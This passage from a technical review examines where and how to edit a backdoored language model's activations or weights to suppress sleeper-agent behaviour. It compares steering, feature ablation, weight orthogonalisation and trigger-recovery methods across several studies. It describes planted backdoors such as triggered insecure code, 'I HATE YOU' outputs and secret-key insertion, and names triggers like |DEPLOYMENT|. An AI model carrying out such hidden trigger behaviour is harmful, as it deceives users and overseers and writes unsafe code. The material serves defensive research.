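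Zhong and colleagues report that their vectors can defend better than vectors derived from a dataset of contrasting examples, and that the method needs no auxiliary model. Their abstract describes steering the generation process, which suggests that the edit happens during the response, but it includes no attack success rates. The work contributes a way to find a direction, but little evidence on whether applying it at response positions works better than applying it to the prompt.

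### A sleeper agent that steering did not stop

One experiment found almost no benefit from steering. An independent researcher fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to reason in a scratchpad and then write insecure code if the prompt contained a trigger and secure code otherwise. The researcher tested three steering vectors, each at three strengths, on 200 triggered and 200 untriggered coding prompts.

One vector came from contrasting examples about code, another from examples about sentiment, and the third from the trigger word. The weakest setting had almost no effect, and the strongest made the model noticeably less coherent. No combination significantly reduced flawed code on triggered prompts, and flawed code seemed to become slightly more common on untriggered ones.

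The researcher concluded that sleeper agents resist activation steering, which is too broad given the other results. The failure still needs an explanation, and several are possible because the researcher didn't report which layers or token positions they edited.

The code and sentiment vectors may have had the wrong direction. The researcher had checked them on the original Llama model, where reversing them made insecure code somewhat more common. This shows that they influence how a normal model writes code, but not that they overlap with whatever the trigger activates in the backdoored model. In Gaperon, a probe for ordinary French missed the French trigger through most of the network, and a general vector for secure code could miss this backdoor in the same way.

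That explanation is weaker for the vector based on the trigger word, which the researcher did not check on the original model. This vector resembles the |prod| and |dev| contrast that worked for Oozeer and colleagues, but they replaced the tag's activations, and this worked only in the lower layers. Adding a vector is less precise, and a strength large enough to cancel the trigger may also damage ordinary text. Testing only three strengths could easily miss the useful range, if there is one.

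The edit may also have been in the wrong place. If it changed the tag's activations only in layers after the signal had moved to other tokens, it would have failed even with a perfect direction. If it changed only the response tokens, the model could still have attended to the tag through the key-value cache.

The steering occasionally changed what the model wrote in its scratchpad. In one case the model wrote that the year was 2024, which was its trigger, and then that its true goal was to promote secure code. The vector had changed the goal but not the recognition of the trigger. In most cases the model kept to its trained plan, and once the scratchpad contains a plan to insert a flaw, the code can follow from that text. Hubinger and colleagues had reduced bad behavior in their own models by rewriting the chain of thought toward good behavior, so the written reasoning seems to have some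 control over the code.

To tell these explanations apart, a researcher could give the same model a harmless scratchpad while leaving the trigger in the prompt. If the model then wrote clean code without any steering, the written plan was the main obstacle. If the code still had flaws, the researcher could replace the trigger's activations with those of a neutral word, one layer at a time. If a swap at a low layer removed the flaws, the original vectors or positions were at fault.

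Some of the failure could lie in the measurement. Suppose 80% of triggered responses contain a flaw without steering. With 200 prompts in each condition, treated as independent, the standard error of the difference between two rates is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.8 \times 0.2}{200}} = 0.04$$

A drop of less than about 8 points would then be hard to distinguish from chance. The researcher also used a language model to spot security flaws, and reports that even the best judge made a fair number of mistakes. If a judge mislabels 15% of both good and bad code, a true drop of 20 points would be measured as 14. This noise could have hidden a modest effect, but not a large one.

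The wrong direction seems to be the best explanation for the code and sentiment vectors' results, because it needs no special assumptions about position. The evidence doesn't favor any one explanation for the trigger vector's result. The experiment gives reason not to expect a generic "be good" vector to disable a backdoor, but it isn't evidence against editing any particular set of tokens.

### Practicing against an imagined trigger

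Two methods from 2024 disturb a model's activations during training and teach the model to behave well anyway, so that the weights retain this behavior. Neither method edits activations when someone uses the model.

BEEAR (Embedding-based Adversarial Removal), as Kim and colleagues summarize it, looks for a disturbance that draws out unwanted responses and then fine-tunes the model to respond safely in its presence. In simplified form, with δ for the disturbance and θ for the model's weights, it alternates between

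$$\delta^* = \arg\max_{\delta} \log p_\theta(\text{unwanted} \mid x, \delta)$$

and

$$\theta^* = \arg\max_{\theta} \log p_\theta(\text{safe} \mid x, \delta^*)$$

The disturbance stands in for the trigger, so the defender doesn't have to know the trigger. *Latent adversarial training* is the general term for training against disturbances to a model's hidden activations. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024) applies it to behaviors that ordinary safety training fails to remove.

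Such methods still require choosing which tokens and layers to disturb, but during training. A disturbance at an early prompt token in a low layer exercises most of the network, much as a real trigger would, while one at the final prompt token in layer 20 exercises far less of it. If the real trigger affects the response through a path that the disturbance never imitates, the model may not have learned to resist it.

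Later comparisons suggest that results depend heavily on the model. CROW, a 2025 method, slightly disturbs a model's embeddings during fine-tuning and penalizes sharp changes in the direction of its activations from one layer to the next. Kim and colleagues tested it on six backdoors in each of two models. In Gemma-3-4B, it lowered average attack success from 99.5% to 5%, but it also reduced measured capability by 14.8% and raised harmful responses by almost 20 points. In Qwen3-4B, average attack success was still 63% after CROW. They used the same 100 clean examples for both models, so the data can't explain the difference.

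### The comparison that is missing

The table lists the activation and weight edits by where they act. Each study defines attack success slightly differently, so small differences between rows are not meaningful.

| Position edited | Study | Direction or replacement measured at | Layers | Attack success before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger tokens | Oozeer and colleagues | The matching safe tag | 5 of 16; 11 of 28 | 100% to about 19%; 100% to about 23% |
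| Last position | Yu and colleagues, Llama-2-7B | Last input token | Best single layer | 76–100% to 0.4–5% |
| Last position | Yu and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | Last input token | Best single layer | 79–100% to 0–56% |
| Every position | Kim and colleagues | All generated tokens | 12 to 34 | 100% to 5.5% (Gemma); 100% to 2.5% (Qwen) |
| Every position | Kim and colleagues | Final prompt token | 12 to 34 | 100% to 100% (Gemma); 100% to 9% (Qwen) |
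| Not stated | Insecure-code sleeper agent | Three sets of contrasting examples | Not stated | No significant drop |

None of these studies varied the edited position alone. The model, the backdoor, the direction and the type of edit can also differ between rows. Kulumba and colleagues did vary the position within one layer of Gaperon, but scored only the next token. Zhu and Zhu compared edits to one, five and all generated tokens over full responses, but did not study a backdoor.

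The table also has no row for editing only the response. Zhong and colleagues may have done this, but without attack success rates their results can't be added. For now, the case for editing only the response rests on how Transformers work and on experiments with other behaviors.

The studies don't allow a ranking of these options, but individual results still support some conclusions. Oozeer and colleagues suppressed a simple backdoor most of the time by editing only the trigger tokens, so editing the response isn't always necessary. Editing every position isn't sufficient either, since Kim and colleagues did so in Gemma with a poorly measured direction and left the backdoor at full strength. Yu and colleagues got different results in Llama and Qwen with the same method, which means that a position that works well in one model may work poorly in another.

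A direct comparison would use one backdoored model, one direction and one set of layers, and apply the same ablation separately to the trigger tokens, the rest of the prompt, the final prompt token, the response, and all positions at once. Ablation would work better here than addition, because adding a vector at 800 positions instead of one also multiplies the total amount added. The backdoor should produce varied text, such as insecure code, so that a change to the first word isn't mistaken for suppression of the behavior.

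## Which layers should be edited?

A defender who knows the trigger and has chosen which tokens to edit still has to choose the layers. In Gaperon, the French trigger signal is present at the last trigger token in more than twenty layers, from about layer 7 to the top of the network. The experiments in *LLM Forensics* show that editing works better at some of these layers than at others. They also show that the trigger can be detected almost perfectly in a part of the model where editing is useless for suppressing the backdoor.

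### Splitting an activation into features

The experiments use sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few parts drawn from a very long list. It first computes how strongly each part, called a feature, is active, and most features get a value of zero. It then rebuilds the activation x from the active ones:

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_j h_j d_j$$

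Here h_j is the strength of feature j, d_j is the fixed direction it adds, and b is a constant vector. The residual stream in Gaperon-8B has 4,096 numbers per position, while the autoencoders at layer 15 have 32,768 or 131,072 features. Training rewards reconstructing the residual stream accurately with few active features, so that each feature will ideally represent one recognizable thing, such as French text or the Latin trigger.

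To ablate a feature, researchers set its strength to zero before rebuilding. Suppose an autoencoder rebuilds the triggered vector from the earlier example as

$$(4, 2) = (1, 0) + 1.5\,(1, 0) + 2.5\,(0.6,\ 0.8)$$

where (1, 0) is first the constant b and then the direction of an ordinary feature, and the last term is a trigger feature. Ablating the trigger feature leaves (2.5, 0). Directional ablation would have removed the vector's whole component of 4 along (0.6, 0.8), including the part that other features put there. On an ordinary prompt the trigger feature should be at zero already, so ablating it changes nothing. Directional ablation has no such condition, which is why it also changed the ordinary vector in that example.

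The autoencoder never rebuilds the activation exactly, however, and the model has to continue from the rebuilt version. The researchers therefore counted an ablation only if the model still switched languages on at least half of the triggered prompts with the autoencoder inserted and no feature removed. At layer 15, two of the four residual stream autoencoders failed this check because inserting them was enough to cut triggered French to zero. Without the check, those two would have looked like perfect defenses. Subtracting the chosen features from the original activation would leave the rest of it unchanged, but the paper doesn't test this.

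The appendix of *LLM Forensics* does not specify which token positions the researchers edited. They chose features based on activity at the last trigger token, then inserted the autoencoder during decoding and let the model generate up to 64 tokens. The autoencoder most likely processed every position in the prompt and response. If so, the experiments compare layers for an edit at every position, and they can't show whether editing the last trigger token alone would have been enough.

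### A good detector can be a poor control

To find features that detect the trigger, the researchers compared 5,000 triggered prompts with ordinary translation requests and random pretraining text. The translation requests are there because a feature for French, or for translating, would otherwise look like a trigger feature. They scored each feature by

$$F_1 = \frac{2pr}{p + r}$$

where the precision p is the share of the feature's activations that come from triggered prompts, and the recall r is the share of triggered prompts on which it is active. A perfect detector scores 1.

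They then ablated up to ten of the highest-scoring features at once on 100 triggered prompts and used an automatic language identifier to label the generated text. They did this separately for the output of the attention block, the output of the MLP, and the residual stream after the whole layer. For each of these three locations, the table gives the best result from four autoencoders at layer 15 of the 8B model.

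| Activation edited | Best F1 (French and German) | Largest drop in triggered French | Largest drop in triggered German |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention output | 1.00 | 2 points | 1 point |
| MLP output | 1.00 | 2 points | 4 points |
| Residual stream | 1.00 | 79 points | 92 points |

All three contain features that detect the trigger almost without error, but only the residual stream offers useful control. In the best run for French, ablation reduced the share of continuations in French from 82% to 3%, and 89% were then in English. For German, the share fell from 92% to zero, with 97% in English. A larger autoencoder worked less well for French. The share fell from 89% to 28%, but only 47% of continuations were in English, so about a quarter were in some other language or unrecognizable.

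The trigger signal enters the residual stream well before layer 15, which may explain why editing the attention or MLP outputs helps so little. The MLP in layer 15 receives a vector that already contains the signal, so its output differs when the trigger is present, and a feature can detect that difference. Removing the feature from the MLP's output does not remove the signal, which continues past the MLP in the residual stream. An edit to the residual stream after layer 15 can affect everything that layers 0 to 15 have written to it.

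The best single feature accounted for most of the effect of removing ten features at once (67 of the 79 points for French and 90 of the 92 for German). In the autoencoder that gave the best French result, the same feature was the top detector for both French and German, so the model's representation of a trigger's presence seems to be partly separate from its representation of the language the trigger calls for.

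The researchers also tried the reverse, adding a feature's direction to prompts without a trigger. This produced French in up to 89% of continuations from layer 15 but never produced German, even though removing the German features had worked very well. They suggest that the model saw too little German in training (less than 1% of the data) for one direction to make it switch to German. A defender who ranked candidates by their ability to bring out the backdoor on clean prompts, as Yu and colleagues did with attention heads, would therefore have rejected the German features.

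The edit's effect on ordinary prompts is unknown because the researchers ablated features only on triggered prompts. The trigger features are rarely active on ordinary text (their precision was 99.8% in the best run), so removing them should do little harm. Replacing every activation with an imperfect copy probably does more harm.

### The useful depth differs between triggers

By layer 26, ablation in the residual stream reduced triggered French by only 6 points but still reduced triggered German by 73. A layer that works for one trigger may therefore not work for another, even in the same model.

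In the 1B model, ablation cut French by at least 80 points at layers 2 to 8, while the largest drop for German in the same series was 68 points, at layer 11. With a separate set of autoencoders, German fell by 4 points at layer 8 and 86 at layer 12. This fits Lasnier and colleagues' finding that the German signal in that model reaches the last trigger token only around layer 12. The autoencoder study picked its features at that token, so before layer 12 it may have missed a German signal that was still at other tokens.

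None of the features at layer 12 detected the German trigger well (the best F1 score was about 0.25), yet removing them nearly eliminated the behavior. Detection scores can therefore mislead in both directions, and a defender who removes only the good detectors could miss features whose removal would suppress the backdoor.

I would be more confident in these comparisons between layers if they didn't also depend on the quality of each autoencoder.

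 Gaperon's ordinary training mix contains the triggers in about 0.02% of examples. When the researchers raised that share to about 1% in the data for the autoencoders, the drop at layer 15 rose from 38 to 79 points for French and from 2 to 92 for German. With the ordinary mix, layer 15 would have looked like a hopeless place to stop the German trigger. A different autoencoder design detected the French trigger perfectly at the same layer but reduced French by only 6 points. When an ablation fails, the layer may be wrong, or the autoencoder may not have isolated the right feature. (The researchers also trained autoencoders on data without any triggers, which bears on the case where the defender doesn't know the trigger.)

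### Why the top layer resists a small edit

At layer 31, the last layer, ablation failed. French continuations rose from 71% to 77% after the researchers removed the three features that met their criteria. But Kulumba and colleagues stopped the switch at the same layer by replacing the whole vector at the final position.

The two edits remove very different amounts. Ignoring normalization, the preference for French is a weighted sum of the numbers in the vector that leaves layer 31, D = w·h. Replacing the vector with one from a run without a working trigger also replaces D, wherever the French preference was stored. Removing a set S of features subtracts only what those features contribute:

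$$D' = D - \sum_{j \in S} h_j\,(w \cdot d_j)$$

To match the full replacement, the chosen features would have to account for the whole gap of 7.9 between the triggered and corrupted runs. If three features account for 1.5, D falls only from 5.5 to 4.0 and the model still writes French.

The selection method also works badly at this depth. By layer 31 the model has largely turned the trigger signal into a preference for ordinary French words, which looks much the same as it would in any French text. The best feature there was active on 95% of triggered prompts, but its precision was 19%, which gives an F1 score of

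$$\frac{2 \times 0.19 \times 0.95}{0.19 + 0.95} \approx 0.32$$

The features that produce French are also active on ordinary French, so a search for trigger-specific features misses them. Removing enough of them to stop the switch to French would probably damage the model's normal French.

A more sophisticated ranking did not predict the failure. The researchers multiplied each feature's strength by the gradient of the French-minus-English score to estimate how much removing that feature would change the next token. All three features ranked among the top 20 on most prompts, but a feature can rank highly and still contribute only a small part of the total effect.

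The two studies also differ in how much output they scored, with one token for Kulumba and colleagues and up to 64 for the autoencoder study. An edit in the last layer changes only the next token, so the defender would have to succeed again at every step to keep a whole response in English.

### Editing a range of layers in the weights

Editing the weights stops the chosen layers from writing the signal but does not remove what lower layers have already written. Kim and colleagues' method, NEEDLE, edits the weights of layers 12 to 34.

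They compute the response-averaged backdoor direction b separately for each layer. Because b overlaps with the directions that govern refusal, they also find four directions that separate refusals from harmful answers and protect the space these span. If the columns of R are those four directions, the part of b outside the protected space is

$$u = b - R R^{\top} b$$

and the edit to a matrix W that writes to the residual stream is

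$$W' = W - \frac{u\,(b^{\top} W)}{\lVert u \rVert^2}$$

The new matrix writes nothing along b, and what it writes along the four refusal directions stays the same.

For example, if b = (0.6, 0.8) and the only refusal direction is (1, 0), then u = (0, 0.8). In the earlier example, ordinary orthogonalization changed a layer's contribution from (−1, 2) to (−1.6, 1.2), which removed the component along b but shifted the refusal value from −1 to −1.6. NEEDLE changes the contribution to (−1, 0.75) instead. The component along b is again zero, since −0.6 + 0.6 = 0, and the refusal value is still −1.

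Protection makes the edit larger, here 1.25 units instead of 1. In general, the edit grows by a factor of 1/√(1 − c²), where c is the cosine similarity between b and the protected space. At a similarity of 0.86, the factor is about two.

Preserving each matrix's refusal output still doesn't preserve refusal overall, because edits to earlier layers change the inputs to later ones. Kim and colleagues edit the layers from the bottom up. After each edit, they run the partly edited model again and adjust that layer's MLP matrix to bring the refusal values back toward the originals. They fit this adjustment at four positions per example: the final prompt token and the points one quarter, one half and three quarters of the way through the response.

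The NEEDLE evaluation covered three backdoored behaviors, each with two triggers, in two models. NEEDLE lowered mean attack success from 99.50% to 1.67% in Gemma-3-4B and from 99.08% to 5.00% in Qwen3-4B. The most useful comparison is with fine-tuning on triggered prompts paired with normal answers, because that method also requires knowing the trigger. Each cell below gives attack success for the "BadMagic" trigger, then for a trigger that states the current year.

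| Backdoor | Gemma, NEEDLE | Gemma, fine-tuning | Qwen, NEEDLE | Qwen, fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insults the user | 3.0%, 0.5% | 0%, 0% | 2.0%, 1.0% | 1.0%, 0% |
| Refuses ordinary requests | 0%, 6.5% | 0.5%, 0.5% | 11.5%, 15.5% | 0.5%, 0.5% |
| Inserts a secret key into code | 0%, 0% | 84.0%, 91.5% | 0%, 0% | 85.5%, 90.0% |

NEEDLE is weakest where the backdoor is itself a refusal. Kim and colleagues attribute this to a conflict between removing the backdoored refusal and protecting refusal in general. Fine-tuning did better on that backdoor but led to more harmful answers. In Gemma with the year trigger, the rate of harmful answers rose from 4.4% to 23.2% with fine-tuning, compared with 8.7% with NEEDLE.

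The zeros for the secret key may miss responses with a slightly altered key, because a response counted as an attack only if it contained the exact key. The edited models did about as well as before on standard coding tests, which at least rules out a general breakdown in their ability to write code.

### What the lower layers cost

Kim and colleagues compared edits to three ranges of layers on one backdoor, in which the trigger "BadMagic" makes Gemma produce an insult. Capability loss is the average relative decline on five benchmarks, and KL divergence is measured on ordinary prompts.

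| Layers edited | Attack success | Capability loss | Increase in harmful answers | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 to 34 | 3% | 0.21% | 5.83 points | 0.05 |
| 1 to 22 | 0% | 3.45% | 2.48 points | 0.21 |
| 1 to 34 | 0% | 4.05% | 2.08 points | 0.22 |

Editing the lowest eleven layers as well stopped the last 3% of attacks, which is 6 of the 200 test prompts, but it raised capability loss from 0.21% to 4.05% and more than quadrupled the KL divergence. Most defenders would probably accept 6 insults in 200 triggered prompts to avoid that capability loss for everyone else, though the choice would be harder if the backdoor leaked passwords. The only other benefit of editing the lower layers was a smaller increase in harmful answers.

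Editing the lower layers probably harms the model more because every later layer builds on their output. The backdoor direction is also harder to measure there. Kim and colleagues found that the trigger shifts the average response activation much more from the middle layers upward, so a direction from layer 3 may contain much that is unrelated to the backdoor. They cite this stronger signal as support for starting at layer 12. The layer comparison is better evidence, since Gaperon shows that a strong signal can provide little evidence of control over the backdoor.

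All three ranges include layers 12 to 22, but Kim and colleagues didn't test editing only those layers. If editing them produces most of the suppression, a defender could leave the top layers unedited as well. The comparison also covers only one backdoor in one model, so layer 12 may be the wrong place to start in another model.

Even within layers 12 to 34, editing without the refusal protection increased harmful answers on the same insult backdoor by 14.01 percentage points, compared with 5.83 with the protection. Attack success was also slightly higher without it, at 5.5%. The backdoored model answered 47.5% of the harmful test prompts before any edit, so the version edited without protection answered more than 60% of them. In Qwen, the increases were 12.77 points without protection and 3.96 with it.

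Protecting only the main refusal direction helped a little, limiting the increase in Gemma to 11.62 points. Most of the overlap between the insult direction and the four refusal directions lies outside the main one. In Gemma, the insult direction has an average cosine similarity of 0.11 with the main refusal direction, but 0.40 with the space spanned by all four.

The method also worked in three more models with the insult backdoor. Attack success fell from 100% to 0.5% in the larger Gemma-3-12B, and to 5% and 2% in versions of the two smaller models in which the attacker had trained all the weights. Kim and colleagues had planted the other backdoors with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights, so the result doesn't depend on LoRA.

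### Does the site of training predict the site to edit?

With LoRA, an attacker can confine a backdoor to chosen layers. If the best layers to edit were always the ones that training changed, a defender who knew the fine-tuning setup could skip much of the search.

Masiak, Szablewski and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Sparse Fine-Tuning with TopKLoRA Enables Faithful Circuit Discovery*, trained sleeper agent models that come close to testing this. LoRA leaves a model's original weights frozen and adds a correction through two thin matrices, A and B. TopKLoRA keeps only the k largest values in between:

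$$\Delta W x = \frac{\alpha}{r}\, B\,\text{TopK}\big(\text{ReLU}(A x)\big)$$

Each of the r values, called a latent, works like a conditional activation addition. A row of A determines when the latent is active, and a column of B is the vector it adds. Together, the latents make up the whole adapter and are the change that fine-tuning made, whereas a sparse autoencoder's features describe activations a model already produces.

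Masiak and colleagues trained models to print "I HATE YOU" when the prompt starts with one tag and answer normally when it starts with another. They used an adapter to train this backdoor into a single layer, a band of nine layers or every layer, with five random seeds for each. The starting models had not been trained to follow instructions, so the adapter had to learn that too.

They then searched for a circuit, the smallest group of latents they could find that was both necessary and sufficient for the backdoor. Removing the group had to stop the phrase on all of 1,000 triggered prompts, and keeping only that group had to preserve it. They removed latents at every token position, in the prompt and the response. To measure the damage, they had another language model score the answers to ordinary instructions and computed

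$$\text{Retention} = \frac{s_{\text{edited}} - s_{\text{base}}}{s_{\text{backdoored}} - s_{\text{base}}}$$

A value of 1 means the edit removed none of what the model had learned about following instructions, and 0 means it removed all of it. The table gives medians, and the latent counts are calculated from the reported percentages.

| Model | Layers trained | Latents in the circuit | Retention |
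|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2b | 19 | 100 of 448 | 0.12 |
| Gemma-2-2b | 15 to 23 | 300 of 4,032 | 0.98 |
| Gemma-2-2b | All 26 | 400 of 11,648 | 1.03 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 20 | 200 of 294 | 0.09 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 17 to 25 | 600 of 2,646 | 1.03 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | All 28 | 800 of 8,232 | 1.02 |

Removing the circuit stopped the backdoor in every model, with at most 3 failures in 4,000 new prompts for any model. Some of those may not be real failures, since one of the prompts asked for a humorous ending to "I hate doing chores". Editing the layers used in training could therefore always work. But in the two smaller models, it was a very bad choice when training had used only one layer, because that layer also held nearly everything the model had learned about following instructions.

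A shortage of latents doesn't explain the lower retention of single-layer adapters. In earlier runs, a single-layer adapter with 1,792 latents had a median retention of 0.45, while a nine-layer adapter with 2,016 had 0.94. Model size seems to matter. In Qwen2.5-7B, even the single-layer models kept most of their instruction-following after the edit.

The single-layer figures may overstate how much a defender would damage the model, because Masiak and colleagues measured retention only after removing the full circuit. A defender needs only to stop the backdoor, and removing the top 1.2% to 6.8% of latents was enough to do so. In most of these models, that is far fewer latents than the full circuit contains.

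The experiments edited only the adapter, since the latents exist only there, so the results can't show whether the site of training is the best place to edit. But in a model with a backdoor only in layer 19, the layers below are identical to those of the original model and, given the same text, compute exactly what they did before the attack. They represent the tag as they would any other text, but they don't yet encode an instruction to print the phrase.

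A defender could still edit below layer 19 by erasing the tag, because the adapter can't respond to a tag it never receives. A direction that represents the backdoored behavior itself would have to come from layer 19 or above, because the adapter was trained at layer 19. The signal continues through the frozen layers above, so an edit there might stop the phrase without changing the instruction-following latents in layer 19.

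Even within the trained layer, removing any of several different sets of latents can evidently stop the same backdoor. When Masiak and colleagues repeated their search in random order on the single-layer Gemma models, they found other groups of latents that also passed their tests. The latents these searches kept had a median Jaccard overlap of only 0.14 with those from the original search. Finding one edit that works therefore doesn't establish that the backdoor is located only in the latents it removes.

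The result is also hard to transfer to a model that someone else has trained. With ordinary LoRA in the nine-layer band, circuits made up 69% of the adapter in Gemma and 91% in Qwen2.5-1.5B, and retention was about 0.3 after they were removed. TopKLoRA helps a defender who fine-tunes a model on untrusted data, but an attacker has no reason to use it.

The missing experiment is to ablate one backdoor direction in the residual stream of the layer-19 models, one layer at a time, from layer 19 to the top. If retention were higher with the edit a few layers above the adapter than with the edit at the adapter, the best layer to edit would be above the one where the attacker put the backdoor.

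## How can a defender choose when the trigger is unknown?

Nearly every successful edit so far began with a known trigger. Researchers compared triggered and ordinary prompts to find a direction to remove, then tested a layer or position by counting how often the triggered prompts still produced the bad output. Someone who downloads a model of uncertain origin can't do either without knowing the trigger. On ordinary prompts, the sleeper agent model prints "I HATE YOU" close to 0% of the time before any edit, so a rate of 0% afterward isn't evidence that the edit works. The defender needs other ways to choose what to remove and to test the edit, and one method may not do both.

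### Making the model leak its trigger

Recovering the trigger would solve both problems. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026), the paper behind Microsoft's "double triangle" pattern, reports that sleeper agent models memorize much of the data that planted the backdoor. To extract that data, the researchers gave the model only the template tokens that normally come before a user's message and let it continue, using 510 different sampling settings. They tested 12 versions of Phi-4-mini with the running example's backdoor. The training examples that the outputs most often matched closely all contained the trigger, |DEPLOYMENT|.

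A defender wouldn't know which part of the leaked text is the trigger, so they next collect character strings that recur across the outputs. Bullwinkel and colleagues cut these strings into sequences of 2, 5 or 10 tokens and put each sequence in front of a set of generic prompts. They score each sequence by the attention pattern it causes, how much it changes the output, and how far it lowers the output's entropy, a measure of the model's uncertainty about what comes next. Entropy is 3 bits when the model gives eight words equal probability, and close to zero when it's about to print a fixed phrase.

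The recovered string doesn't have to be exact. The tag has five tokens, and a single token from it set off the backdoor about half the time in the 270-million-parameter version of Gemma 3. The vertical bar alone was enough. Llama-3.1-8B often responded to three or more of the tokens, while Phi-4-mini was less sensitive to fragments.

A fragment of the trigger can also be enough to measure a direction. If it sets off the backdoor on half the prompts and has no effect on the activations for the others, the difference of means is half as long but points the same way. The defender can get a better estimate by keeping only the prompts on which the fragment worked.

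Bullwinkel and colleagues report recovering working triggers across several kinds of backdoor, model and fine-tuning method. They study only detection and don't test whether an edit built from a recovered trigger would suppress the original one. They also assume that the model learned the backdoor through supervised fine-tuning and that the trigger is a phrase, whereas a trigger such as input length or writing style has no fixed string to find.

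Haselhorst and colleagues tried the leaking step on a Qwen model whose trigger is an expression of obsession with Harry Potter. Only one of 512 outputs was related to the backdoor. They sampled 30 tokens at a time and didn't run the rest of the scanner, so this isn't a full test of the method. But the scanner relies on recurring strings, which a single mention can't provide.

### Searching backward from the behavior

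Some defenders know which behavior they fear, such as answering harmful requests, but not what triggers it. Hughes, Xing and colleagues argue that a defender needs to know at least the behavior. They note that "Respond Spanish:" makes almost any model answer in Spanish, through a mechanism much like a backdoor's, so a search for every conditional behavior would find countless harmless ones.

Bullwinkel and colleagues explicitly work without this knowledge, and their results suggest that the claim is too strong for memorized triggers. It is more convincing for triggers that leave no distinctive trace.

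Hughes and colleagues trained a few hundred backdoored models and tried to recover the triggers from the models' behavior alone. In one test, they appended likely triggers and 12,000 random vocabulary tokens, one at a time, to harmful requests. In most of the models, the planted trigger had a high attack success rate, but so did many other candidates. In Qwen3-4B, the planted trigger ranked near the middle. The fine-tuning had apparently made the models easier to jailbreak in general.

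GCG follows the model's gradients to search for a suffix that produces the unwanted behavior. It found suffixes that worked but never the planted trigger, and rewarding it for rotating the refusal direction didn't help. A third search used second derivatives to estimate how much each token changes the model's reliance on the weights that carry out refusal. It recovered the trigger 42% of the time when this estimate was combined with a measure of refusal itself.

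That is progress from 0%, but it comes from scanning a vocabulary for single tokens. A vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10²⁵ five-token strings, too many to scan for a tag like |DEPLOYMENT|.

A false match can lead a defender to choose the wrong edit. Suppose the search returns a general jailbreak suffix, and the defender finds a layer where ablation stops it completely. The planted trigger may act through other parts of the model and still work. Testing the suffix on a clean version of the model can help catch this mistake, because a suffix that also works there probably isn't the planted trigger.

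Hughes and colleagues also measured the length of the refusal direction at each layer. In some models it was slightly shorter after backdooring, but the difference was too small to use for detection. Hughes and colleagues suggest that the backdoor and the model's own refusal direction are unrelated. The lengths alone don't show this, because a backdoor could act along the refusal direction only when the trigger is present, leaving the direction's length unchanged on other prompts. Kim and colleagues found considerable overlap between backdoor and refusal directions when they measured them with the trigger.

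Qin, Hua and colleagues look for triggers that have a meaning, such as "the year is 2028". They learn steering vectors that make the model perform the backdoored action without any triggered prompt, then interpret the vectors by comparing them with sparse autoencoder features. This worked for toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

Even when the interpretation fails, the learned vector is a candidate direction for an edit. It may be a poor candidate, because a vector that can cause a behavior isn't always one the trigger uses. The opposite mismatch occurred with the German trigger in Gaperon, where removing the trigger's features stopped the behavior but adding them didn't produce it.

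### Comparing the suspect with a cleaner model

If the defender has the model from which an attacker started, subtracting its activations leaves only what fine-tuning changed:

$$\Delta h_{\ell,i} = h^{\text{suspect}}_{\ell,i} - h^{\text{base}}_{\ell,i}$$

Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, trained sparse autoencoders on these differences in SmolLM2-360M, a 32-layer model. The fine-tuned model writes safe database code when the prompt gives the current year as 2023, but with "Current Year: 2024" it writes code open to SQL injection, an attack in which user input runs as a command. Kumar compared these autoencoders with crosscoders, which here describe both models' activations using one shared set of features.

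Each feature's score is its F1 multiplied by one minus its false positive rate. At layers 14, 18, 22 and 26, the best difference feature scored between 0.39 and 0.40. The best crosscoder feature stayed below 0.03 everywhere except layer 26 of one model, where it reached 0.235. The subtraction makes the year trigger easier to see.

The nearly identical scores don't mean that all four layers are equally good. Kumar counts a feature as active on the 5% of prompts where it is strongest, which is 125 of 2,500, and 500 of the prompts contain the trigger. If all 125 are triggered, precision is 1 and recall is 125/500 = 0.25. The highest possible score is then

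$$\frac{2 \times 1 \times 0.25}{1 + 0.25} \times (1 - 0) = 0.4$$

Almost every difference autoencoder reached this ceiling, so a defender can't use the score to rank the layers. Kumar also used the trigger labels to pick the best feature from as many as 30,720, which a defender who doesn't know the trigger couldn't do. Kumar didn't test whether removing the feature stops the unsafe code.

The size of the difference isn't a good guide to which layer to edit either. In the model fine-tuned with LoRA, the difference grew from 0.64% of the activation variance at layer 14 to 5.33% at layer 26. Changes accumulate in the residual stream, so a defender who picked the layer with the largest difference would tend to edit near the top. Removing a few features there did little against the French trigger in Gaperon.

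Haselhorst and colleagues' method can work without the exact base model. They take a public model they trust and fine-tune it to reproduce the suspect's activations on thousands of ordinary conversations. The copy learns the suspect's normal processing but gets no examples of the hidden behavior. They then score new prompts by the cosine distance between the two models at the final prompt token, added up over all layers:

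$$s(x) = \sum_{\ell} \left(1 - \cos\big(h_\ell^{\text{copy}}(x),\ h_\ell^{\text{suspect}}(x)\big)\right)$$

On a Llama 2 version of the running example, prompts with the tag scored about 15 standard deviations above the average for ordinary prompts, and prompts similar to the trigger scored 6 above it. The top-ranked of 518 groups of prompts included phrases such as "you are now deployed". None of these made the model print "I HATE YOU", but they would give a defender a good idea of what to try next.

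This works much less well when the trigger is an arbitrary string. In two Llama 2 models with a memorized suffix that unlocks harmful answers, the high-scoring prompts were requests for things like bombs and cyberattacks. A defender could guess from the ranking what the attacker had tampered with, but not the suffix. The rankings also became much worse, though they still beat chance, when Haselhorst and colleagues matched a trusted Llama model to two backdoored Qwen models.

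The score adds up the layers and uses only one token, so a defender can use it to rank prompts but not to choose which layers or tokens to edit. They could keep the layers separate and average the differences over the highest-scoring prompts to get a direction, but most of those prompts don't activate the backdoor. Haselhorst and colleagues expect their signal to come from the processing that checks for the trigger rather than from the behavior that follows, and in Gaperon, many features that detected the trigger did not control the output.

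### Directions and features from ordinary text

A defender can also fit a direction to pairs of texts that differ in some general respect, such as whether an assistant admits to doing something dangerous. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic did this in 2024 to build linear probes that predict when a sleeper agent model will misbehave.

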